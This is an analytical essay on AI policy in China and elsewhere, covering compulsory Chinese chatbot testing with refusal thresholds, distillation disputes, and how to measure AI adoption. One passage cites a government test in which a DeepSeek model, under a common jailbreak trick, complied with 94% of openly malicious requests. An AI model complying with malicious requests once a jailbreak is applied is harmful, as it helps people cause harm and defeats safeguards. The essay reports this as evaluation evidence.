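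Private firms nevertheless build most of China's leading models. A hedge fund founded DeepSeek, Alibaba is a listed company, and Moonshot AI is a start-up. By August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max were among the four highest-ranked models with public technical reports, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026).

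Public research helped produce some of these firms. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua, a public university. The state also pays for AI research through the National Natural Science Foundation of China and institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. China leads the world in AI publications and citations, but the United States produces more of the top models, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

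### What Chinese officials test

Unlike the United States and Britain, China makes testing compulsory. Since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public. An official technical standard requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. To stop developers from building a model that refuses everything, the standard also limits refusals to 5% of a set of acceptable questions.

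These rules give officials regular access to information about models, whereas CAISI has to negotiate for that access. But much of the testing is about politics. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". Officials may therefore learn in detail how a model answers questions about the Communist Party but very little about how often it makes mistakes in a hospital.

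Other Chinese bodies study dangers more like those that concern CAISI and UK AISI. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks including hacking, biological weapons and manipulation. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents China in dealings with foreign testing institutes. It connects existing organisations, such as Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, instead of running one large testing centre.

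Chinese companies have published less about their own tests. Anthropic says in *2028* (2026) that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it has a reason to choose unflattering figures. The Chinese companies may also have run private tests.

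China is therefore a mixed case. Its government knows a good deal about the models it regulates, but much of that knowledge is about whether they comply with the state's demands. If the official count of users is right, China has achieved wide use without the public knowledge about reliability that Frazier and Rozenshtein want. But if Microsoft's figure is right, use in China is no higher than in Brazil or Mexico, and a strong push from the state has so far achieved rather little.

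### The gap and the dispute over distillation

Leading Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones by mid-2026. The gap looks smaller in the performance ranking that Stanford HAI uses, where Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The two results are compatible, because a lead of a few months may amount to only a few points on a test that both models do well on.

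American officials and companies attribute part of China's success to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves work because the stronger model's developer has already worked out how to produce good answers. The developer using distillation still needs a capable model to start from, skilled engineers and enough chips for training.

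Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing it on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

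Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and closed loopholes in its controls on chip exports. The estimate combines the two measures, so it doesn't show how much distillation alone helps Chinese developers. A better test would compare how quickly they catch up with models they can query freely and with models they can't, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which at first went only to selected partners. If Chinese developers took much longer to match Mythos than to match similar models that were publicly available, distillation would probably be important. If they took about as long, their own research would explain more of their progress.

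Distillation lets a follower copy a model's abilities without learning how they work, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. A country that wants to stay ahead by building better models may gain more from detecting such copying than from publishing interpretability research, which its rivals can read for free. Detection benefits from combining company and government knowledge, because developers see the suspicious accounts and intelligence agencies may know who is behind them. But copying alone cannot put a follower far ahead, because it depends on someone else having a better model.

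### Two readings of the American lead

Those who doubt that government understanding is needed say that capital, chips and talent explain who leads. The figures on building AI mostly support them. American companies have by far the most money, and Stanford HAI says the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of the chips made by the Chinese company Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese labs also name the shortage of chips as a main constraint.

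Defenders answer that public money helped produce some of those advantages. It funded early work on reinforcement learning and supported universities where many people who now work at private labs began their careers. American national laboratories also did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers now use to print the smallest features on advanced chips, although chip companies paid for a large part of that research.

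That history also shows that research paid for by one country can easily end up in the products of another country's companies. The only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, ASML, is Dutch. The United States kept some influence because the machines contain American technology, and it has used this to help keep them out of China. The early research therefore contributed to a national advantage, but only after decades, through a foreign company and with the help of export controls.

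The supply of talent also depends on government, through universities and visas. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. If talent explains the American lead, admitting more of these people might do more to protect it than a bigger testing centre. Officials don't need to understand frontier models to issue visas or fund basic science.

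The defenders' second answer is that leadership should be judged by use rather than invention. That is reasonable. Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but agrees that a country with slightly weaker models could gain the advantage by using them better. But this test doesn't clearly favour the defenders, because the UAE and Singapore pass it without much research on frontier models, and the American shortfall in use could be due to language, industry, age or habit as easily as to ignorance about how models fail.

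They also say that the harm from ignorance will come later, perhaps in an accident like the one Matheny warned Congress about. Most of the figures in the table cover a year or less, so the table can neither support this claim nor rule it out. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say what they expect and by when, for instance that hospitals and power companies in countries with little public testing will have abandoned more AI systems by 2030 than those elsewhere. Otherwise, they can explain any year without a disaster by saying that the harm has not arrived yet.

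### Why five countries cannot settle it

With so few countries, patterns can appear by chance. If two rankings of three countries are unrelated, they will still be identical one time in six. With five countries, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. A researcher would need about 47 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate relationship between testing and use (a correlation of 0.4). The international network of testing institutes had ten founding members, including the European Union.

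The countries also differ in too many ways. Singapore is small, rich and largely English-speaking, while China is none of those things. A researcher who controlled for income, language, age, industry and access to chips would have as many variables as countries, and could fit the data perfectly without finding out which ones mattered.

Leadership in AI may produce government understanding at least as much as it results from it. A government has more reason to study AI if its citizens already use it or its companies already build it. The American centre can test new models before release because their developers are nearby and willing to cooperate. Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make it easier to take safety seriously, since labs in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. The UAE's strategy came before the surge in AI use there, so the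 surge is less likely to have caused the strategy, but a rich and ambitious government could have caused both.

Use is also hard to measure. Microsoft's estimates are based on data from more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted for people who use other devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), so they are less reliable where people mostly use phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is also limited in parts of China. Microsoft's 16.3% works out at about 160 million working-age Chinese users, while the official count is over 700 million people of all ages. The official count is six months newer, but use can't have grown that much in that time.

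Whether the United States leads China in AI use depends on the measure. On Microsoft's figures for late 2025, the United States was 12 points ahead. National figures are closer. A survey cited by Stanford HAI found that 56% of American adults used generative AI by early 2026, and Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) puts China's rate above 50%. The gap is smaller still among organisations, with 90% of respondents in North America and 88% in Greater China telling a 2025 McKinsey survey that their organisation used AI. China may even lead in global use of models, since the Yicai article reports that all of the top six models on one usage ranking were Chinese. People who believe that state direction works and people who believe it doesn't can therefore each find figures to support their view.

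None of these figures measures whether people use AI for anything important. A student who asks a chatbot one question and an engineer who relies on a model all day both count as users. Budgets are an equally crude measure of what a government understands. Prabhakar and colleagues compare national policies in much more detail, but they score what the policies provide on paper and don't estimate results.

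### What better data would look like

Countries could start with a common survey that records how many hours people work with AI, how often they let it act without checking, and how many systems they have withdrawn after a failure. It should include hospitals, banks and public agencies, because many existing surveys leave some of them out and better knowledge is most likely to matter there.

Governments could also require the developers they fund to publish results on common tests. India's government selected 12 organisations to build models, and Agarwal and Jain found that ten of them had published no standardised results in the areas surveyed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those developers have weak models or just haven't reported their results. The missing results would also undermine any attempt to judge whether the public funding had worked.

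Comparing regions within one country would remove many of the differences found between countries. Microsoft has begun publishing estimates for American states and counties in *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Researchers could use data like these to see whether businesses in Connecticut, which now has a pilot programme for private AI verifiers, adopt AI faster than similar businesses in neighbouring states. They would need figures from before and after the programme began, in case Connecticut was already ahead.

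An experiment would be better still. A health ministry could choose 400 hospitals considering the same AI system and give 200 of them, picked at random, a detailed report on its failures. If 42% of the hospitals with the report adopted the system within a year, compared with 30% of the others, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 80. The ministry could then check whether the informed hospitals also made fewer mistakes, and whether those that turned the system down had good reason to. The experiment would cost little, take about a year, and test whether knowing how a model fails changes what a hospital does with it, though it would not show whether the country had gained on its rivals.
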